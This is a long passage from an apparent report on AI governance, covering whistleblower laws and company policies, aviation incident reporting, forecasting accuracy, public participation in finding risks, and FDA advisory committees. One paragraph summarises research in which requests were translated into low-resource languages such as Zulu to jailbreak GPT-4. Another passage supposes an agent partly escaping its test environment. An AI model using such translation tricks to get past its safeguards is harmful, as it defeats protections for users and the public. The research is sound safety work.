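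An earlier draft of California's bill gave the anonymous channel to any employee, although it set the harm threshold at 100 people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments restricted who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Lowering the threshold to 50 people broadened the law, but it probably matters much less than the restriction on eligibility, because hardly anyone who foresees an AI catastrophe can say whether it would hurt 50 people or 100. The restriction leaves out the employee for whom a channel is most useful, someone in data-centre operations or sales who happens to see what the safety team has missed. The law also applies only to employment contracts under Californian law, so it doesn't cover Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

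The two routes also have different standards of proof. An employee who goes to the authorities needs "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists, while one who uses the anonymous internal channel needs only a "good faith" belief. According to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer good faith for both because it would be simpler for employees. A good faith standard would help people who see only part of a system and cannot prove much, but it would also protect people who are sincere and badly wrong. That is easier to accept inside a company than in a complaint to the state.

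The EU's 2019 directive covers far more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel, have an impartial person follow up on each report, and give feedback within three months. If a company dismisses someone who made a report and the case goes to court, the company must prove it had another reason. The European AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025, and the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

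Like most whistleblower laws, the EU directive protects reports of legal breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. An employee in Europe may therefore be protected when reporting some dangers that the law in most American states would not cover.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect private-sector staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law is broken. It would also stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration, where the public never hears of them. In June 2026, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as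 an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending it to contractors. It was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill its best chance of reaching a vote. They favour the "substantial and specific danger" standard partly because courts have applied it for decades without requiring anyone to foresee a catastrophe.

### What developers promise their staff

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, and the following summer the Future of Life Institute found no other leading developer that had published its whole policy. OpenAI's staff can report concerns to a manager or the legal department, or anonymously to a hotline. The company's 2025 safety framework also says that any employee may raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company implements it. Because implementation is included, an engineer could object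 to a test that followed the rules exactly but still missed the danger.

Anthropic's procedure lets employees anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy. In October 2024 the company also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise their employer, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees who think the policy itself is too weak have a less obvious route, because the company can follow a weak policy without breaching it. Anthropic does, however, ask staff to criticise its draft risk reports.

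Google and Meta prohibit retaliation in company-wide codes of conduct that also cover topics from bribery to harassment. xAI gave the subject about one sentence in its 2025 risk framework, assuring staff of protection if they told government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Every large developer must now give its covered employees in California an anonymous channel for raising concerns. But the companies wrote their own policies, so the wording is weak evidence of how they handle reports. Outsiders would learn more from a yearly count of reports received, upheld and still open, and from the average time to an answer.

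### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what happens to them

The best evidence that insiders see trouble first comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed the fraud in 216 cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7%. Employees thus exposed about as many as the two groups whose job was to look for fraud did together, though most cases came to light in other ways.

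Money appears to strongly influence whether employees report wrongdoing. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reports that New York's City Council is considering a similar proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for violating laws. This would not reward employees who report dangers that are still legal.

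Fraud also differs from AI risks in that the wrongdoing has already happened and a court can eventually confirm it. An employee who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon is making a prediction. If the company adds a safeguard and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the warning was right.

Companies whose employees use internal hotlines more tend to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, even though companies sometimes worry that a busy hotline will make them look bad. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), examined nearly two million reports made by employees of more than 1,000 public American companies through one hotline provider, NAVEX. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a fairly large but not unusual difference, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4%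 smaller settlements over the next three years.

This is only a correlation. A company whose managers listen to staff probably also treats its customers better, and would face fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. Still, the finding makes it hard to see a lack of hotline reports as a good sign. For AI developers, the result is encouraging about everyday failures, such as mishandled data, but much less informative about rare disasters, which barely appear in lawsuit records.

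Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person had lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties. This probably exaggerates the usual danger, because a list of famous frauds leaves out employees who quietly won the argument. In a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of those who thought their agency had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats of them. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group, 79% of American workers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. Both survey figures depend on what workers themselves count as retaliation, which can range from being dismissed to being treated coldly at meetings.

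Even when it is clear that someone was dismissed, the motive can be disputed. For example, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed its adult mode, but says the reason was unrelated.

People seem more likely to report concerns when retaliation would hurt them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states raised unemployment benefits, which makes losing a job less painful. Unemployment benefits would mean little to an AI researcher, whose wealth may consist mostly of shares in the employer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Protecting a researcher's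 salary but not those shares would leave most of the threat of retaliation in place.

### How pilots report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

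The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes anything that could identify the crew, looks for patterns and sends out alerts. The regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, unless they involve crimes or accidents. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

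In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reporting by aviation staff confidential and free from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, found that reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change. The number of incidents surely didn't rise sixtyfold in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have been incidents that controllers would previously have kept quiet about. The figures don't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

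Much of this could work for AI. A neutral body could collect reports of near misses from all developers and warn the others without naming the company involved. Suppose an agent got partway out of its test environment before someone noticed. The engineer who had misconfigured the test would have a reason to report the mistake promptly instead of quietly fixing it.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation, because thousands of crews fly the same aircraft but only a few companies train frontier models. An alert about a new kind of model might identify both the developer and the team. Pilots also mostly report unintended mistakes, under rules that everyone accepts. An employee who says the chief executive is knowingly taking too much risk is making an accusation, and a promise not to punish honest mistakes does not resolve it. Such cases need an investigator with power over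 executives, and NASA was never meant to have that power over airlines.

### From exit agreements to public resignations

OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

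That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement and SB 53's anonymous channel each meet part of those demands. No large developer is known to have adopted the last demand.

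A lawsuit against xAI may show how well ordinary law protects someone who raises safety concerns. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon became a manager, alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for pressing for safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba flouted those instructions and dismissed Kim just before a planned safety presentation to the company's leaders. Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. Neither company immediately commented, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

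SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost the job, so the complaint presents the dangers as likely violations of existing law. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) lists the areas of law as internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. A court may not need to decide whether Grok was dangerous, because under Californian law the case can depend on whether Kim reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law or would do so.

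In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later more than 1,300. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it did not call for anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. Staff can evidently speak freely about the industry when their employers agree with them, but this is poor evidence of how safely they could object to their own employer's next model.

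Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. One of them, alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down, though they were also under other pressures to do so, including the summer's break-ins.

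Coxon repeated the warning to the New York City Council on October 5. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a more specific claim from the testimony: AI systems write most of these companies' code, and employees review it less carefully than they used to. An internal investigator could test this claim by sampling recent changes and counting how many a person had actually read. The forecast that humanity will probably lose control of AI is much harder to investigate, and might not qualify as a "specific" danger under either SB 53 or the federal proposal.

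Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified at the same hearing under subpoena. A subpoena gives former employees some protection against the accusation that they broke a confidentiality agreement. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current employees to come forward on the record or confidentially (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

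The willingness of a few famous researchers to speak out is weak evidence that other staff can. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, who also have considerable freedom to speak publicly. A contractor who labels training data, or an engineer whose visa depends on the job, has no such bargaining power.

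### The employer's side

Employers have a fair complaint about false alarms. NAVEX's benchmark report for 2023 found that the median company substantiated 45% of the reports it received. The rest did not hold up or could not be proved. Investigating a concern about a frontier model takes the time of scarce specialists, who may also be testing the safeguards. A false alarm still usually does much less harm than missing a serious fault. The harm becomes large only if every report automatically stops a launch, so companies have good reason to let the investigator decide which reports are urgent.

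Leaks are a more serious worry, because an employee who shows a journalist how testers got past a biological safeguard may give those instructions to everyone who reads the article, even if the motive is good. SB 53 therefore protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but does not mention the press. The European directive also protects public disclosure, but mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

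Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse to punish staff who raise concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which gives the critics' side, recounts that OpenAI accused three safety researchers of mishandling sensitive information when it dismissed them in October. The researchers dispute the accusation. A company that wants staff to trust its channel for raising concerns should say in advance exactly what they may tell a regulator or an outside evaluator, and have someone other than the offended executive judge whether they disclosed too much.

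Some people will also present a grievance as a safety concern. An employee who expects to be fired soon for poor work might file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation. SB 53 makes this a real risk for employers, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company can meet that standard if it keeps honest performance records, but probably not if it comes up with its reasons afterwards.

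Motives are a poor guide to whether a report is true. Someone who resents a manager may be the only person angry enough to report that the manager skipped a test, and an investigator can check the test records without settling their dispute. The EU's whistleblower directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, but protects those who had reasonable grounds to believe a report that turned out to be wrong.

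## Whether wider participation finds risks that insiders miss

Review boards, outside evaluators, citizens' panels and whistleblowing channels all take time and money, and part of the case for each is that someone new will notice a danger that a developer's safety staff have missed. Advocates expect people with different experience to notice different kinds of risk. A nurse, for example, might realise that a chatbot's confident tone would stop patients from questioning a wrong dose, which a chemist testing for nerve agents has no reason to think about. Sceptics think most participants would repeat the same few fears from the news and suggest many things that cannot happen, and that scarce specialists would have to spend their time reading it all.

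Lists of AI risks repeat one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that gathered 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and fitted most of them into 24 categories. But broad categories hide differences that matter to a developer. One includes both a government's autonomous weapons and a lone amateur misusing a chatbot, and a safeguard against the amateur would do little to stop the government.

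### Why independence matters more than headcount

Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a particular hazard. If 20 reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and with 40 reviewers it falls to 1.5%. But if they all trained in the same field and would overlook the hazard for the same reason, they all miss it whenever one does, so the chance of missing it stays at 90% however many the developer hires. Adding one person with a different background could then improve the chance of finding the hazard more than adding another 20 reviewers from the same field.

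The same problem arises when people estimate how likely a danger is and an organiser averages their answers. Say each forecaster's errors have a variance of σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. For n people, the variance of the average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging forecasts cancels the mistakes people make separately but not the ones they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance of the error to 55% of one person's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 50%.

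Adding weak forecasters can make an average forecast less accurate. AI models are a cheap way to add forecasters. The best are now roughly level with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. The ten best bots trailed the humans by a negligible 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Weak contributors do less harm to a list of hazards than to an average, because a reviewer can cross out a bad suggestion without losing a good one.

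People's answers stop being independent once they see each other's. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see what others had guessed. Those students' guesses moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that people who brainstormed alone and then pooled their lists came up with more ideas than the same number of people brainstorming in a group.

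A developer that wants to find new hazards should collect people's lists of hazards before showing them its own, because a reader who starts from a draft will probably think mostly about the hazards already in it. Criticising a draft, as Anthropic's staff do with its risk reports, is still a good way to catch errors.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many hazards nobody has found. In an invented example, staff list 40 hazards and outsiders, working separately, list 30. Twenty hazards are on both lists, so the two groups have found 50 different ones. The outsiders found half of the staff's 40. If they also found half of all the hazards that exist, their 30 must be half of the total:

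40 × 30 / 20 = 60

About ten hazards would then be on neither list.

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to notice, but some are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are 18 obvious hazards, which both groups found, and 132 that are hard to spot. Staff found 22 of the hard ones and outsiders found 12, with two in common, which is about what chance would produce. The lists still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, so the formula still gives 60. But the true total is 150, and the two groups have missed 100 hazards rather than the ten that the formula implies. Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If nobody in either group expects a model to have some ability, no hazard that depends on that ability will appear on either list, and the overlap will not show that anything is missing.

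Software engineers have used similar methods to estimate how many defects a document contains. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Lionel Briand and colleagues, 2000) compared such estimates with the actual number of defects in documents that several inspectors had read. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

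The estimate can also be too high. Groups with very different expertise may list few of the same risks even if together they have found nearly all of them. The estimate also depends on whether somebody counts "criminals shut down a hospital" and "patients miss operations" as the same hazard, and counting five fewer matches would raise it from 60 to 80. Still, if two groups with similar expertise work separately and their lists barely overlap, there are probably many risks that neither has found.

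More contributors also bring more false alarms. Suppose a developer invites 100 more people, each adds five new items, and one item in 20 is a real hazard. Staff then have 500 items to check, 25 of them real hazards. At two hours an item, that takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one specialist. The work would be worth the time if one of the 25 could kill thousands of people, but not if all 25 were minor.

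### What 272 experts ranked highest

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds.

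The experts worked from the 24 existing categories. For each category they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Assuming no extra precautions, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The average ratings for these five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance.

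Those probabilities may well be too high. The participants specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. Specialists were not always more worried, though. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th in specialists' severity ratings but eighth when all the experts chose their three biggest concerns from the whole list. People from other fields may have noticed something that the severity scale left out, or they may just have remembered recent news.

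The panel had nine members from frontier AI companies, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. These groups are too small to show whether developers' staff rank the risks differently from outsiders, or what people in those regions would worry about. Geography may matter, though. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues (2023) translated forbidden requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with about 1% in English. A tester who worked in Zulu might have found this weakness quickly, although Yong and colleagues found it using only Google Translate.

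The experts all worked from the same list of risks, so the study cannot show whether a broader panel would find risks that the list left out. It does help a developer decide which known risks deserve the most attention.

### How experts and skilled forecasters have fared

Forecasts are easier to check than lists of hazards because many eventually turn out right or wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

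The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate all new technology. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

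The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was not correlated with forecasters' views on the risk of human extinction, so a developer cannot use these scores to decide whose warnings about rare catastrophes to believe.

AI experts may learn faster than skilled generalists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

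Two studies of biological risk found errors in opposite directions. In one, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

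Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a similar mix of people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI help would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, a slightly lower share than in the group without AI. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the gap between the groups is uncertain.

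These results are consistent if experts underestimated how much models knew and overestimated how well novices could use that knowledge in a laboratory. A developer that relied only on biologists might have tested for dangerous knowledge too late and then overestimated the immediate danger from novices. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with current ones.

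Experts, superforecasters and the public can also all miss the same thing. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a regular survey of all three groups, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. The groups gave similar estimates of about 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

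Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so this outcome alone does not prove the forecast unreasonable. But a developer that had consulted all three groups would have heard roughly the same number from each, and might have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

People who worry about AI in general can still fail to foresee a particular danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions by 421 volunteers, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They predicted several test scores well. But their median forecast was only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. They also expected AI to score 62% on a set of professional cybersecurity tasks,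 and it scored 82%.

Employees can forecast well about their own company, at least on ordinary business questions. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal betting markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets' forecasts had as much as 25% less squared error than those of company experts, although Google's employees were too optimistic. Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers (2009) also found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. A developer that polls its staff about a launch may therefore get fewer independent opinions than it has employees, and those opinions may be too optimistic. These markets covered things like sales and deadlines, which, unlike catastrophes, come up often enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

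### What members of the public add

People with no special training think of many harms that a test for bioweapons would not reveal. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnicities to imagine uses for a system like today's chatbots and for a much stronger one. Each participant then chose one use and described what could go wrong if somebody misused it or it worked badly. They also described what people would lose if nobody developed it, which a developer looking only for dangers could easily leave out.

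On misuse, 35% of participants mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harm. About 6% mentioned human extinction. Some thought that AI failures would make people lose trust in doctors and other institutions. Mun and colleagues present this loss of trust as an addition to experts' lists of harms. But participants largely overlooked harm to the environment, which fewer than 2% mentioned.

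This modestly supports the case for wider participation. Mun and colleagues compared the answers with lists that experts had published earlier. Some experts might also have mentioned distrust of doctors if they had been given the same questions and the same 25 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4 sorted about three-quarters of the answers into categories, and its agreement with human researchers was only moderate to substantial. The study did not test how plausible each harm was, or whether a developer had already planned for it.

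Laypeople and experts also weigh the same possibilities differently. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated 71 statements about AI in ten years' time. The public saw a clear risk in AI that could understand and empathise with emotions, while the experts' average risk rating was close to neutral. Both groups thought AI that could optimise itself was risky, but the experts saw much more benefit in it. The researchers supplied the statements, so the ratings don't show whether people would have thought of these dangers themselves.

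The public sometimes agrees with experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Experts and the public disagreed more about whether AI would help people make difficult decisions, which 58% of experts but only 37% of the public expected. Members of the public know a good deal about how they make decisions and form friendships, so a developer has more reason to take their doubts seriously on these subjects than on the date of the next mathematical breakthrough.

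### The comparison nobody has made

Outside testers have the clearest record of finding what insiders missed, because developers confirmed and fixed many of the faults these testers reported. Most were technical weaknesses in models and monitoring. The evidence that employees notice misconduct early comes largely from cases of corporate fraud. Machine-learning researchers seem to anticipate AI progress better than superforecasters do, and superforecasters may be better than virologists at judging what a novice can do with AI, but few studies support either claim. Members of the public readily raise everyday social harms, though Mun and colleagues did not show that any developer had overlooked one.

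None of these studies gave a developer's staff, outside specialists and members of the public the same model and asked each group to list what could go wrong. A developer could do this before its next release. Each group would get the same description of the model and write its list separately. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each item would then merge duplicates and judge which hazards were plausible. The developer could count how many plausible hazards came from only one group, how long the false alarms took to check and, a year later, which of the listed harms had happened. This last check would mostly test foresight about common harms, because a year is far too short to show who was right about a rare catastrophe.

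## Whether advice and warnings change the decision

Suppose a developer's outside testers find ten hazards that its own staff missed. These findings make people safer only if the executives delay the launch, add a safeguard or drop the model. People who favour consultation think executives often act on such findings, because few want a written record of having overruled an expert if the model later hurts someone. Sceptics think executives usually ask for advice after making up their minds, then mention the consultation to show how careful they were.

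Both could be right about different decisions. An adviser might easily persuade a company to reword a warning to users but have no effect on whether the company releases the product.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Advice that changes a decision leaves little trace. If a tester reports a fault and engineers fix it the next day, no newspaper will cover it. An executive may even drop a plan before the advisers hear of it, knowing they would object. But when executives reject a warning and something then goes wrong, the person who gave the warning has good reason to call a journalist. Anyone who relied on press coverage would conclude that companies hardly ever listen to advice.

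Companies' own accounts are biased the other way, since they mostly mention the advice they took. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces a group of outside specialists in psychology and related fields. It reports that members helped the company choose which parental controls to build first, and that their comments changed the tone of the messages ChatGPT sends to parents of teenagers in distress. The advice had a real influence, but on a feature OpenAI already wanted to build.

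Counting how often decisions match the advice doesn't show whether the advice changed them either. If executives and advisers initially agree on 16 of 20 decisions, and the executives come round to the advice on two of the other four, then 18 decisions (90%) match the advice. If the executives had never changed their minds, 80% would still match. The share of initial disagreements that the advisers win, here two out of four, does measure influence, but calculating it requires knowing what the executives intended before they heard the advice, which almost nobody outside a company knows.

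### How American drug regulators treat their advisers

The best-measured comparison comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Before some of these decisions, it convenes an advisory committee of independent medical and scientific experts, along with representatives of patients, the community and industry. The committee hears and discusses the evidence, normally in public, and usually votes on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

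*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. Members voted at 219 of these meetings on whether to approve a new drug. They favoured approval 149 times, opposed it 66 times and tied four times. The table shows how often the FDA followed the majority vote.

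| Committee's vote on a new drug | Followed after one year | Followed as of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column of results leaves out eight votes because the committee voted on the same drug again later. In six of those cases, the committee opposed the drug the first time and supported it the second. The FDA approved all eight drugs after the second meeting.

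A year after the meeting, the FDA had followed unfavourable advice about as often as favourable advice. It eventually approved a third of the drugs its advisers had voted against. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies can finish another clinical trial in 700 days, so many of the later approvals may have been based on evidence the committee had never seen. Daval and colleagues caution against counting all of them as the FDA overruling its advisers.

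Some agreement would occur by chance, because both the committees and the FDA favoured most drugs. After one year, 69% of the untied votes had been favourable and the FDA had approved 63% of the drugs. If the votes and the decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would still match this often:

(0.69 × 0.63) + (0.31 × 0.37) ≈ 55%

The FDA's decisions matched its advisers' votes 86% of the time. That is far above chance, but it does not prove that the votes changed anything, since the FDA's own scientists read the same trial results and may have reached the same conclusions. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may correctly predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. Their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

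The cases of open disagreement are more informative, at least about the limits of advice. Advisers voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until further trial results were available, but the FDA approved both without waiting. Advisers also voted to defer approving pembrolizumab, which was already sold for other cancers, for a new use in breast cancer. The FDA waited for the trial results in that case, then approved the new use without consulting the advisers on them.

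The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in 2021 after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the 2023 study. The approval damaged the FDA's reputation only because the committee's vote was public.

An agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA may simply have wanted to save time, since the meetings take a lot of preparation. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review, interprets the same data more harshly, arguing that the FDA uses the committees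 to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. The pattern is consistent with that interpretation, but voting records don't show the FDA's motives.

Votes also leave out much of what advisers think. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examined how often cancer specialists said at these meetings that they had struggled to answer yes or no. A specialist who votes yes reluctantly, hoping for a strong warning on the label, counts the same as one who votes yes without reservations. If the FDA followed such a vote but ignored the reservation, the decision would still be counted as agreement.

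Developers should not expect to match these rates just by setting up a committee. The FDA does not earn money from the drugs it approves, whereas a developer judges its own product. The committees' advice is also public, so the FDA faces consequences for ignoring it that a company with confidential advisers avoids. Still, the comparison shows that a decision-maker can usually end up agreeing with its advisers even when they have no veto.

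### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT involved a new feature rather than a new model, but the company still had to decide whether to accept known risks. Participants in its 2025 public survey had leaned towards allowing erotica for adults, though they were judging sample answers and not this product. OpenAI's advisers on well-being opposed the plan.

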